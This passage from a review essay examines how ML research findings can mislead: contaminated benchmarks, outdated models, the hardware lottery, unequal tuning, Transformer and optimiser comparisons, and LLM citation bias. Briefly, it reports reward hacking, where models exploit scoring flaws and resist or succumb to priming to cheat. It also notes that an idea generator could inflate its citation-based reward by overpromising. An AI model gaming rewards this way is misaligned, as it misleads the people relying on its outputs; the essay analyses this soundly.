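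*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Contamination seems to best explain why the gains are so much larger on old benchmarks, but it may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a large gain on Qwen and MATH-500 is poor evidence that a new reward works. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on several model families and including a random reward as a control.

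### How far academic evaluations trail the best models

A finding can also mislead because the model tested is out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models in academic evaluations trail the best ones available. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

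In the median paper, the model tested was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap is growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of testing, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the others. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who state the date may be unusually careful, so the gap across the whole literature could be larger. But a typical evaluation almost certainly tests a model well short of the best.

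Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts present their conclusions as about "AI" in general instead of the particular model tested. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on. A finding that "AI fails" at a task may therefore apply only to a cheap, old model with its best features switched off, and readers can easily miss this.

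Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why researchers chose the models they did, and they didn't repeat any evaluation with a better model. An old model can be the right choice, such as when studying how a particular training method works. But authors or readers make a mistake when they apply the result to models that nobody tested.

### Why safety researchers study the same few models

Researchers who study a model's internals have fewer models to choose from than those who only test answers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its outputs, generally requires access to the model's parameters, as do safety experiments that retrain a model to see whether a dangerous behaviour appears or disappears. If the best models are closed, outside researchers have to use weaker ones for this work.

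Licences narrow the choice further. Laufer and colleagues found that over 60% of the licences developers report on Hugging Face are permissive, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT. But users must accept conditions or share information before downloading some major models, including Llama. This is a small obstacle for one researcher but can be a nuisance for a team that wants to publish a modified version.

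Size is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K2, a popular open model, has 1 trillion parameters. It uses only 32 billion of them for each token, but at 16 bits per parameter the whole model takes up 2 terabytes. A 7-billion-parameter model fits on a single graphics card, although training all of its parameters takes several times as much memory as running it. Longpre and colleagues found that the median downloaded model in 2025 was smaller still, at 406 million parameters, although a few very large models raised the mean to about 20 billion.

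Once researchers have studied a model, others have more reason to use it. Someone who wants to test a published claim about Qwen2.5-Math-7B has to use that model, and the new paper gives the next researcher another reason to choose it. This is cumulative advantage again, but it has a practical benefit, because each study adds to what people know about the same model.

The dispute over spurious rewards illustrates these pressures. Its experiments repeatedly use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 7B, or close relatives of them, all of which are small enough for a university team. OLMo is also attractive because its developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The experiment with two stages of OLMo-2 depended on those versions, while Wu and colleagues had to infer the contents of Qwen's training data from the model's outputs. Such openness is becoming less common. According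 to Longpre and colleagues, models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 40% in 2025. These examples come from a single debate, so they can't show which models are most popular in safety research as a whole.

The choice of model can change a safety finding, just as it changed the findings on rewards. Safety researchers worry about reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size. Teams that each studied only one of these model families might have reached opposite conclusions about how common the problem is.

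Using the same model still makes results comparable, as using the same benchmark does, and helps researchers find one another's mistakes. Being able to rerun the experiment on the same model helped Wu and colleagues challenge the spurious-reward results. But ten studies of one model aren't ten independent tests of a general claim, because a flaw in the model can affect all of them.

Adding a second model family takes little extra work, keeps most of the benefit and reduces the risk, provided that the families are really separate, which can be hard to tell. Chen and colleagues' distilled Llama has Llama's architecture, but it was trained on the outputs of another developer's model and may have picked up what that model had learned about the test. The family trees on Hugging Face record fine-tuning, adapters, merging and quantisation, but not which model's outputs were used for distillation,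 so two models can share a flaw even if they have no recorded ancestor in common.

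## Are the most widely used methods the best ones?

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the usual model for testing new rewards, but it turned out to be misleading. There is similar reason to doubt that the methods nearly everyone uses are the best ones. Most large language models are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Developers often train them with Adam or its close relative AdamW, which set how far each parameter moves at each step. These methods may have become standard because they work. Many researchers have tried to improve on them, and a company that found something clearly better would save a lot of money on training. But it may also be because they came early and suited the computers and software of the time. Researchers then spent years refining them, while possible alternatives got little attention.

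Both explanations can be true of the same method. The disagreement is about whether a rival method would now be better if it had received the same refinement, software and hardware. Nobody can rerun history to find out, but past cases and controlled comparisons provide some evidence.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An early idea that lost out this way was the analytical engine, a general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s. He never built it, partly because he couldn't make the parts precisely enough, and engineers had to rediscover its main principles a century later.

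Hooker's main example is the neural network, which spends most of its time multiplying matrices. Multiplying two matrices, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, gives a million numbers, and a computer can calculate each of them without waiting for the others. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, can't take much advantage of this because it works through instructions largely in sequence and fetches data from memory through a narrow channel. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed GPUs for video games and animation, and researchers began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s.

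According to Hooker, most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but deep neural networks were not widely accepted until about three decades after the first ones were designed. GPUs greatly reduced the number of processors needed to train them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

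Software also affected which methods researchers used. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly programmed in LISP and Prolog. Both languages handle logical rules well, so they suited symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a computer to apply, but they were awkward for neural networks.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar delay in machine translation. Researchers put a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, but few others adopted the idea for almost a decade. Once GPUs had made larger networks practical, neural systems came to dominate the field's annual competitions within about two years, and Google Translate switched to them in 2016.

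If an idea fails on one kind of hardware and succeeds on another, the hardware probably made a difference, but it may not have been the only cause. New techniques arrived along with the GPUs, including attention, which lets a network select which parts of a text to use for each word.

An idea would count against Hooker's thesis if it won despite running badly on existing machines, or kept losing after suitable machines had arrived. Symbolic AI is a partial counterexample from her own history. The dominant programming languages and several specialised computers of the 1980s favoured it, which may have prolonged its success, but it still lost its lead.

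Successful methods can also influence which chips get made. Google designed its Tensor Processing Units for neural networks after these had proved useful, so today's chips suit today's methods partly because those methods succeeded. Saphra and colleagues encourage researchers to use this influence by writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to produce them.

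Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She gives the example of capsule networks, an image recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. This makes them harder to develop, but it doesn't show that they would beat ordinary networks on a chip built for them.

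Few companies are likely to build a new chip on speculation. In 2020 Hooker estimated that developing one costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers prefer methods they expect to last. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, worries that chips designed around Transformers could sideline alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining it over several steps. But Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, also thinks progress is faster when researchers concentrate on methods that existing chips can run.

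A method that runs well on the chips people own is, in practice, better for those people. Someone choosing how to train a model this year can reasonably ignore how another method might perform on a chip that doesn't exist. The hardware lottery matters more to a funder deciding which ideas to support for the next ten years.

### Path dependence and its critics

A field's choice is path-dependent if it depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) explained how an early lead can become permanent. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, he modelled two technologies that both become more valuable as more people adopt them.

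Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version of the model with numbers. Half of the users lean towards technology A and half towards B. A user gets a payoff of 10 from the preferred technology or 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already chosen it. If A has $n_A$ users and B has $n_B$, a newcomer who leans towards B will choose A anyway when

$$8 + \frac{n_A}{10} > 10 + \frac{n_B}{10}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n_A - n_B > 20.$$

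Until one technology is 21 users ahead, each newcomer is equally likely to choose either one, so the lead goes up or down by one at random. Reaching a lead of 21 takes 441 newcomers on average. After that, every newcomer chooses the leading technology, and the other is locked out. Chance therefore decides which technology ends up with all the new users, whereas in the urn example, which involved only copying, the two methods could share the users in any proportion indefinitely.

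Neither technology is better overall in that version. But Arthur (1989) argued in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that a market can also settle on the worse option. In an example that Puffert reproduces, A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten users, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to later users, so they choose it too. If a hundred users all choose A, their payoffs total 1,450, but they would have totalled 1,750 with B.

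The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that somebody could profit from preventing this kind of lock-in. Suppose a company owns B and knows these numbers. It could pay the first ten users 6 each and the next ten 3 each, or 90 in total. The payments would make B as attractive as A until B no longer needed them, and the company could recover the money from later users. A market therefore stays with an inferior technology only if nobody knows about the better one or nobody can profit by promoting it.

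Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of choice. The first is arbitrary but does no harm. The second is one that people regret only because of what they learn later. The third is a mistake that people could have avoided, or could still correct at a cost below the benefit. Only the third kind would show that the market had failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis found no convincing documented case of it.

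The VHS video format had a clear practical advantage that overcame the early lead of its rival, Sony's Betamax. Betamax had a lead of about two years in the United States, but VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer. By the middle of 1979, VHS was outselling Betamax there by more than two to one. Technical experts found no general advantage in Betamax's picture quality, contrary to the popular story that it was the superior format.

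Puffert replies that people usually lack the foresight to avoid a bad outcome, and that market failure was never the main concern of those who study path dependence. This matters for AI methods because an inferior method is still inferior even if everyone chose it sensibly on the evidence they had. The slow acceptance of neural networks mostly fits this description. Some researchers argued in the 1980s that neural networks needed massively parallel computers, but specialised machines were expensive and had too few buyers.

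Liebowitz and Margolis also criticise claims that an abandoned technology would be better today if people had invested in it. They give the example of electric cars, which some economists thought might have been the wiser choice around 1900. Such a claim cannot be refuted because it depends on discoveries nobody made. The same problem affects any claim that capsule networks would have won on different chips.

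Unlike video formats, published AI methods usually have no owner, so it is harder for a sponsor to recover the cost of promoting one. But a large developer can benefit from a better training method even if nobody else adopts it. According to Yazdanbakhsh, training the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 took about 1.72 million GPU hours. A method that reduced this by 10% would have saved about 172,000 GPU hours on that model alone. A big improvement that works on existing chips is therefore unlikely to go unused for long, but a small improvement or one that requires new hardware might.

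### How unequal tuning creates a gain

Controlled comparisons can show whether a popular method is better now, but only if researchers treat both methods fairly. Most methods have settings, such as the learning rate, which researchers tune by training with different values and keeping the best result.

Suppose two methods are equally good. Each trial of either method uses randomly chosen settings and gives a score from a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. The inventor of the new method runs 50 trials with it but only 5 with the old one, then reports the best score for each. On average, the best of 5 trials is about 72.3 and the best of 50 is about 74.5, so the new method appears to be 2.2 points better only because it had more trials.

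The inventor will also get this kind of result most of the time. Each of the 55 trials has the same chance of being the best, so the new method, which had 50 of them, wins with probability 50/55, or 91%. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, not just the normal one.

Rerunning the two winning versions may not reveal the problem. The gap will tend to disappear if the scores varied because of luck, such as the random numbers at the start of training. But it will remain if they varied because some settings are better than others, since the new method really does have better settings. To discover the mistake, other researchers would have to run another 45 trials with the old method, much as Lee and colleagues did when they tuned plain LoRA as carefully as its variants.

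Researchers can just as easily bias a comparison against the new method. If they train both methods with settings that other people developed for the old one, the new method may perform badly even though it would do well with settings tuned for it. Identical settings therefore don't guarantee equal tuning, which matters when interpreting the two main tests of changes to the Transformer.

### Changes to the Transformer in 2021

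A Transformer's attention layers update each token's representation with a weighted average of information from other tokens, and its feedforward layers then process each token separately. By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to these layers, but the most widely used models included few of them.

To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of the changes in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their baseline was a Transformer with 223 million parameters. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it separately for language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each version to translate from English to German. With a few exceptions, they kept the settings fixed and matched either the number of parameters or the amount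 of computation.

Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement. Many of those that helped were minor, such as replacing the simple function inside the feedforward layers with one called SwiGLU. Others made the model larger or slower. For example, one change to the output layer improved the results but made the model almost 40% slower.

Most of the remaining successes came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for their tests. This suggests that a method's performance can depend on details of the surrounding software. It could also mean that the inventors knew how to get the best out of their own methods, since three of them, Fedus, Shazeer and Tay, were among the paper's authors. Narang and colleagues tried to rule out mistakes by asking the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code. Six replied, and all said it was correct.

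Even a correct implementation can put a method at a disadvantage. Product key memory, which looks up stored information instead of calculating everything, should need only slightly more computation than the baseline. It needed far more in this codebase, which handled its operations inefficiently. The fixed settings may have hurt other methods. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, had a loss of 2.40 early in training, compared with 2.18 for the baseline (lower is better), although its inventors had reported that it was better. Narang and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic to expect a method to work without tuning.

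The original design therefore held up well against most proposed changes, although its software and settings helped it. Later developers adopted several of the changes that did well in the test. SwiGLU is now part of the standard design that newer studies use as a baseline, and mixture-of-experts layers appear in some of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Transformer has remained widely used partly because developers have added such improvements to it, which is some evidence that merit helps explain its popularity.

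### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. They tested 19 modifications, or 20 by their own count, which includes the unmodified baseline. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter version on the same 23 billion tokens, then averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks.

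Several of the modifications alter how attention assigns weights. A standard Transformer gives each of $n$ tokens a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so even an irrelevant token gets some attention. Zhao and colleagues define a replacement, Softpick, as $\max(0,\ w_i - 1/n)$, where $w_i$ is a token's softmax weight and $n$ is the number of tokens. If four tokens have softmax weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, Softpick subtracts 0.25 from each and replaces negative results with zero. The new weights are 0.25, 0.05, 0 and 0, so the last two tokens get no attention.

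The baseline's average score was 48.3%. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Modification | What it changes | Difference from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Removes small attention weights | +0.9 |
| HybridNorm | Moves a normalisation step in the feedforward layers | +0.7 |
| QK-Norm | Normalises the inputs to the attention scores | +0.5 |
| GeGLU | Replaces SwiGLU with a close relative | +0.1 |
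| HyperConnections | Adds several channels between layers | −2.0 |
| SSMax | Rescales the attention scores | −6.2 |
| Sigmoid attention | Calculates each attention weight independently | −16.1 |

Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times with different random numbers, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six more than two below, and seven in between. But with 19 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one result that looks significant at the usual 5% level. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues found that only Softpick and HybridNorm clearly helped, while five others clearly did harm.

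The evidence for the two improvements is weaker than this suggests. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the random variation, but the correction treats that estimate as exact. Zhao and colleagues also ran Softpick three times and applied a test that allows for the uncertainty. It gave a p-value of 0.0053, meaning chance would produce such a large difference about once in 190 attempts if Softpick had no effect. Multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of comparisons gives 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Softpick probably helps a little, but more runs are needed to confirm it. The losses of six points or more are far too large for the same doubt to apply.

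Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the versions with 3 billion parameters. Softpick worked normally, but HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Seven modifications that had beaten the baseline in the smaller models also beat it in the larger ones, which suggests that some of the small gains were real. However, all seven were compared with a single run of the larger baseline, and if that run was unusually poor, they would all look better than they are. Their order also changed, so the smaller models were a poor guide to which modification would help most.

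Sigmoid attention was the biggest failure, but researchers who compared only the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, might have considered it a reasonable alternative. Its loss was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, while its benchmark score fell by 16 points.

Zhao and colleagues trained all the versions with the same learning rate and other settings, without tuning them for each method. A different learning rate might have prevented HybridNorm from breaking down. The experiment therefore shows what happens when somebody adds a modification to an existing training set-up and changes nothing else. This is a useful test, because many people would use a new method this way, but it favours the design that the set-up was developed for.

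On this evidence, the standard Transformer is hard to improve with a single change, and its lead over its variants probably reflects both merit and years of refinement. The evidence for its lead over other kinds of model is more limited. Zhao and colleagues excluded state-space models, which carry forward a compact summary of the earlier text, and linear attention, which avoids comparing every pair of tokens. Narang and colleagues tested some designs that replaced attention with simpler operations, and most performed poorly, but their models were small by current standards.

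To compare widely used methods fairly with these alternatives, researchers would also have to decide what to hold equal, such as running time or the number of arithmetic operations. Two models can use the same number of operations and still take different amounts of time, because GPUs perform some operations much faster than others. Comparing the models by time shows which is more practical now, while comparing them by operations gives a better idea of which might perform better if chips supported both equally well.

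### Adam and AdamW

Optimisers such as Adam are even harder to compare fairly, because the same learning rate means different things for different optimisers. Training calculates a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how a small change to it would affect the loss. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, it changes the parameter by

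$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the gradient stays at 0.01, both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ settle at 0.01, so Adam moves the parameter by the full learning rate. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and moves the parameter only a hundredth as far. A comparison that gave both optimisers the same learning rate would mostly measure how well that number happened to suit each of them.

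This scaling is an advantage of Adam because it makes the size of each step depend less on the size of the gradients. But the later corrections that Raff and Farris describe showed that the original version could be improved. Adam, like the Transformer, has lasted partly because researchers have revised it. AdamW, for example, changes how training shrinks parameters to keep them from growing too large.

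The two studies of the Transformer didn't set out to compare optimisers, so they can't establish whether AdamW is better than its current rivals. They do show that the choice of optimiser can affect other comparisons. Narang and colleagues trained most of their models with Adafactor but switched to Adam for two modifications that had performed poorly without it. If they had used Adafactor for every model, those two modifications would have looked worse than they were. Zhao and colleagues used AdamW throughout, so they didn't see the full benefit of any modification that works best with another optimiser.

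Adam's lead therefore probably reflects tooling as well as merit. When researchers develop new architectures with AdamW, they tend to keep the ones that train well with it. New optimisers are then tested on models that were selected for working well with AdamW.

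## What changes when AI systems choose what to cite and build on?

The Transformer and AdamW became standard because human researchers chose them. AI systems now influence such choices by searching for papers and selecting which to cite, recommending baselines and datasets (as Li and colleagues' system does), and judging which research ideas are promising. If they follow the citation record, popular work will gain an even larger lead. But a language model can read hundreds of abstracts in the time a person takes to read a few, so it might find good papers that people overlook.

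### Eleven models and 120 papers

A model may cite a well-known paper because of its reputation, its place in the search results or its content. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to isolate the effect of content. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or famous. For each of 120 prompts, they drew 30 of the papers at random and asked a model to write a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. They gave the model the real titles and abstracts with invented authors and random years, and left out venues and citation counts.

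The limit of ten was essential because models in pilot runs without it cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable preference.

For comparison, Alemohammad and colleagues simulated choosing the same number of papers at random from the same lists. The most cited tenth of papers received 15.6% of these random citations, which is more than 10% because some papers are chosen more often by chance. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of their citations to the tenth they cited most. Each model also never cited between 2 and 20 of the papers, although a typical paper appeared in about 30 lists. Under random choice, the chance of a paper in 30 lists getting no citations would be $(2/3)^{30}$, or about 1 in 190,000.

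The preference came almost entirely from the text. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved each title and abstract to a record with a different author, year and set of lists, GPT-5 mini's citations followed the text. When they had other models rewrite the abstracts, its preferences hardly changed as long as the rewrite kept the meaning, even if it shared almost no phrases with the original. About 5% of the variation in its preferences came from the invented details, mainly the authors' surnames, even though these details carried no information about the papers.

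Models tended to favour papers about core methods over papers about applications such as 3D object detection. They may have learned this preference from the citation record during training, or they may apply similar criteria for what makes a paper citable. Alemohammad and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, because a model could still recognise a rewritten paper by its content.

### Why mixing models removes less than half of the excess

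Having researchers use different models would be a limited remedy, because the eleven models mostly favoured the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often each model cited each paper than random choice would. The average correlation between two models on this measure was 0.65. It was 0.77–0.83 for models from the same company and still 0.63–0.70 for models from different companies. In a given list, 19% of the papers were not cited by any of the eleven models.

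Bibliographies show the effect of this agreement. Two random selections of ten papers from 120 have $10 \times 10/120$, or about 0.83, papers in common on average. Two bibliographies by the same model shared 0.496 papers more than that. When Alemohammad and colleagues mixed all eleven models equally, the excess fell to 0.356, which implies that two bibliographies by different models shared about 0.342 more papers than chance. If researchers divide their work equally among $L$ such models, two bibliographies come from the same model with probability $1/L$, so the average excess is

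$$\frac{1}{L}\times 0.496 + \left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)\times 0.342.$$

With eleven models, the excess falls by 28%, to 0.356. Adding more models of the same kind could never reduce it by more than 31%, because 0.342 of it would remain.

Alemohammad and colleagues also searched for the best unequal mixture. It removed about 45% of the excess, but mostly by giving no weight to the eight models with the strongest preferences. Using only the best single model would have removed 40%, so diversity contributed little.

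Shared preferences could also change how cumulative advantage works. In the urn example, either method can win by luck. If the first users all consulted models with the same preference, the same method would tend to win every time, which would make the outcome more predictable but no better.

The experiment doesn't test this directly, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in later lists. But Alemohammad and colleagues added the models' own papers to the collection over eleven further rounds, using eight of the models. By the end, the collection held 1,320 generated papers and the original 120, and a list of 30 contained only two or three originals. The models cited an original paper 63% of the times it appeared, up from 33% at the start, but the originals' share of all citations fell from 100% to about 16%. The citation rate for originals rose partly because each list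 contained fewer of them, so a model that preferred originals was more likely to cite each one. Within a single round, the same paper also tended to be cited more often in lists with fewer originals. The models may also have preferred the originals because they were better papers.

### The comparison with experts

Eight researchers who knew the subject completed 53 of the 120 prompts, and their choices looked random. The tenth of papers they cited most received 18.9% of their citations. The equivalent share was 18.7% for random choice on the same prompts and 24.5–31.9% for the models. The experts only had to select papers, while the models had to write about them, but the models' preferences were about as strong when Alemohammad and colleagues asked them only for a list.

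Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the models' preference can't be simple relevance, because competent readers would have recognised relevance too. The evidence is thin. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the result mostly reflects that person's choices. The other seven experts' choices also looked random, but those experts completed too few prompts to show much. A careless reader would produce the same result as an expert with no consistent preference.

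The prompts also named only a broad topic, knowledge distillation or model compression. Someone writing a real paper usually has a narrower question, which would make some of the 30 papers much more relevant than others. For a general review, it seems reasonable to cite core methods before applications, as the models did. The close agreement between the models is a stronger finding because it doesn't depend on the experts, but it may not hold for other topics, since all 120 papers were about one.

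### Citing from memory

Earlier experiments let models suggest any paper from memory, so reputation could play a larger part. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, without searching. Only about 43% of its 274,951 suggestions matched a real publication in their database. Of the matches, about 90% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

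A model reproduces references to famous papers more accurately, so keeping only the suggested references that exist will remove more of the obscure ones. To allow for this, Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's existing suggestions with an equal number of the most cited references from each original paper. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations.

Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in six somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.1. They removed sentences with citations from 2025 conference papers and asked each model to write a replacement with the same number of references. The models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. For contrasting citations, which include baselines, the difference was larger, and the models also chose older papers than the human authors did.

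The models also wrote fewer contrasting citations than the human authors did. When the original sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was contrasting in only 35–51% of cases. Someone who relied on these suggestions might therefore overlook a strong recent competitor and compare a new method with an older, popular one that is easier to beat. This is an inference from the models' citations, since Liu and colleagues didn't ask them to plan experiments or recommend datasets.

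The studies by Algaba and Liu and their respective colleagues tested what models recall, but an AI system with a search tool can work from real abstracts. Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation. Its models invented at most 1.2% of references per prompt on average, but they still favoured the same papers. Search can therefore largely prevent invented references without making citations more varied.

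### What published papers show

Authors can reject a model's suggestions, so the citations in published papers may be quite different from those in these experiments. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used the wording of abstracts to identify scientists who probably wrote with a language model. These scientists cited more diverse work, including more books and newer, less-cited documents. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also reports that model-assisted papers had more references, on a wider range of topics, than other papers from the same period.

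These results measure something different from the experiments, which may be why the two seem to conflict. A paper's wording can suggest that its author used a model to write it, but not whether the model chose the references. Some authors may have used a model only to improve their English, and others to find unfamiliar terms before searching for papers themselves. Scientists who adopt new tools early may also have already had wider interests. A longer, more varied reference list isn't necessarily better, because it may include papers that have little to do with the argument.

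Individual reference lists can also become more diverse while the field becomes less so. Suppose two authors each cite ten papers from their own specialties, with none in common. If a model adds the same five papers from a third specialty to both lists, each list covers more topics, but a third of each list now matches the other. Alemohammad and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans as early evidence of this kind of pattern, in which AI tools make individual scientists more productive but narrow the focus of science overall. That study concerns AI tools in general, so it doesn't show that citation suggestions cause the narrowing.

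The experiments show that models have strong, similar preferences when they choose on their own, but published research hasn't yet shown that these preferences have made citations more concentrated.

### Training a judge on citation counts

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as a training signal. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. From 2.1 million arXiv papers, they made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same narrow field and about the same time, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as better. Without this matching, a model judging the pairs could have scored well just by choosing older papers or papers from larger fields.

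Two papers could form a pair if their citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations could form a pair, but papers with 100 and 80 could not. About 83% of the pairs came from physics and 10% from computer science.

Tong and colleagues then used GRPO to train existing language models as judges. The models read the two papers' titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked the one they predicted was more cited, receiving a reward for each correct choice. In one example, the judge correctly chose GSPO over a paper on generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer.

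In the tests, Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was correct both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
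| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The training pairs ended in 2024, so the judge didn't just memorise the outcomes of the 2025 papers. It also got better at judging pairs by the same author and pairs on very similar topics, so it is less likely to have learned only which authors or subjects are popular.

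However, these comparisons were fairly easy. In the main test, the better paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The ICLR pairs came from the top and bottom 10% of submissions by review score. The judge may do much worse on papers of similar standing, where researchers most need help.

Special training also mattered less for the strongest general models. Without it, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test, about one point behind the trained judge. In computer science, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% compared with the trained judge's 83.5%, and two other general models also beat the judge.

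This accuracy is still evidence that cumulative advantage does not merely amplify early luck. If early luck alone decided which papers became popular, nobody could predict those papers from their abstracts. Large differences in citations must therefore depend partly on something in the text, which could be merit, a fashionable method or an attractive claim.

### Using the judge to train an idea generator

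Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of the judge to train models that propose research ideas. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025, the model wrote several follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won.

Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro judge which of two ideas had more potential impact, with the majority vote deciding the winner. Ideas from a trained model with 30 billion parameters beat those from its original version 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time on papers published after those used in training.

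Most of this improvement didn't depend on citation data. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary language model without citation training as the judge that supplied the reward, the resulting model still won 73.0% of comparisons with the original. Equally good models would each win 50%, so this judge produced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement. Training the judge on citations added the other 8.5 points, or 12.5 on the later papers.

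Tong and colleagues also compared the trained model with the three models that served as evaluators. It won 54.2% of these comparisons on average, beating GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but losing to Gemini 3 Pro. All the votes came from AI systems, and nobody carried out the ideas. If the evaluators' preferences are as similar as those of the models in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, their three votes are much weaker evidence than three independent opinions. The trained model may have learned to write in ways that language models rate highly, and this evaluation would not distinguish that from better research.

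### What a citation reward can and can't teach

A citation reward can teach a model which questions and methods attract researchers in a field. It can also teach the model to prefer an idea that many people could use over one with a single narrow application. Such knowledge is especially useful to a researcher entering an unfamiliar field.

A reward based on an idea's abstract can't teach a generator whether the idea will work. Unlike most published abstracts, the abstract of a proposed idea describes results that nobody has obtained yet. Two ideas with the same abstract receive the same reward, even if only one would work. A generator could therefore raise its reward by promising more, and no experiment would expose the false claim. Citations to published papers may carry some information about reliability, as Raff's reproductions suggest, but only after other people have had a chance to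 try the work.

The judge can also learn to favour papers for unfair advantages that appear in the text, such as the name of a popular model or the use of a very large one. Hiding the authors' names doesn't prevent this. If one of two equally good papers gets ahead by pure luck, its abstract shows no sign of it. Such cases make the judge less accurate, but over many pairs they don't produce a consistent preference.

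Citation counts also cannot show what would have happened without a paper. A paper that starts a new line of research and one that joins a popular line just in time may be cited equally often, in which case the reward gives them the same score. The reward also penalises work that takes years to find readers, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

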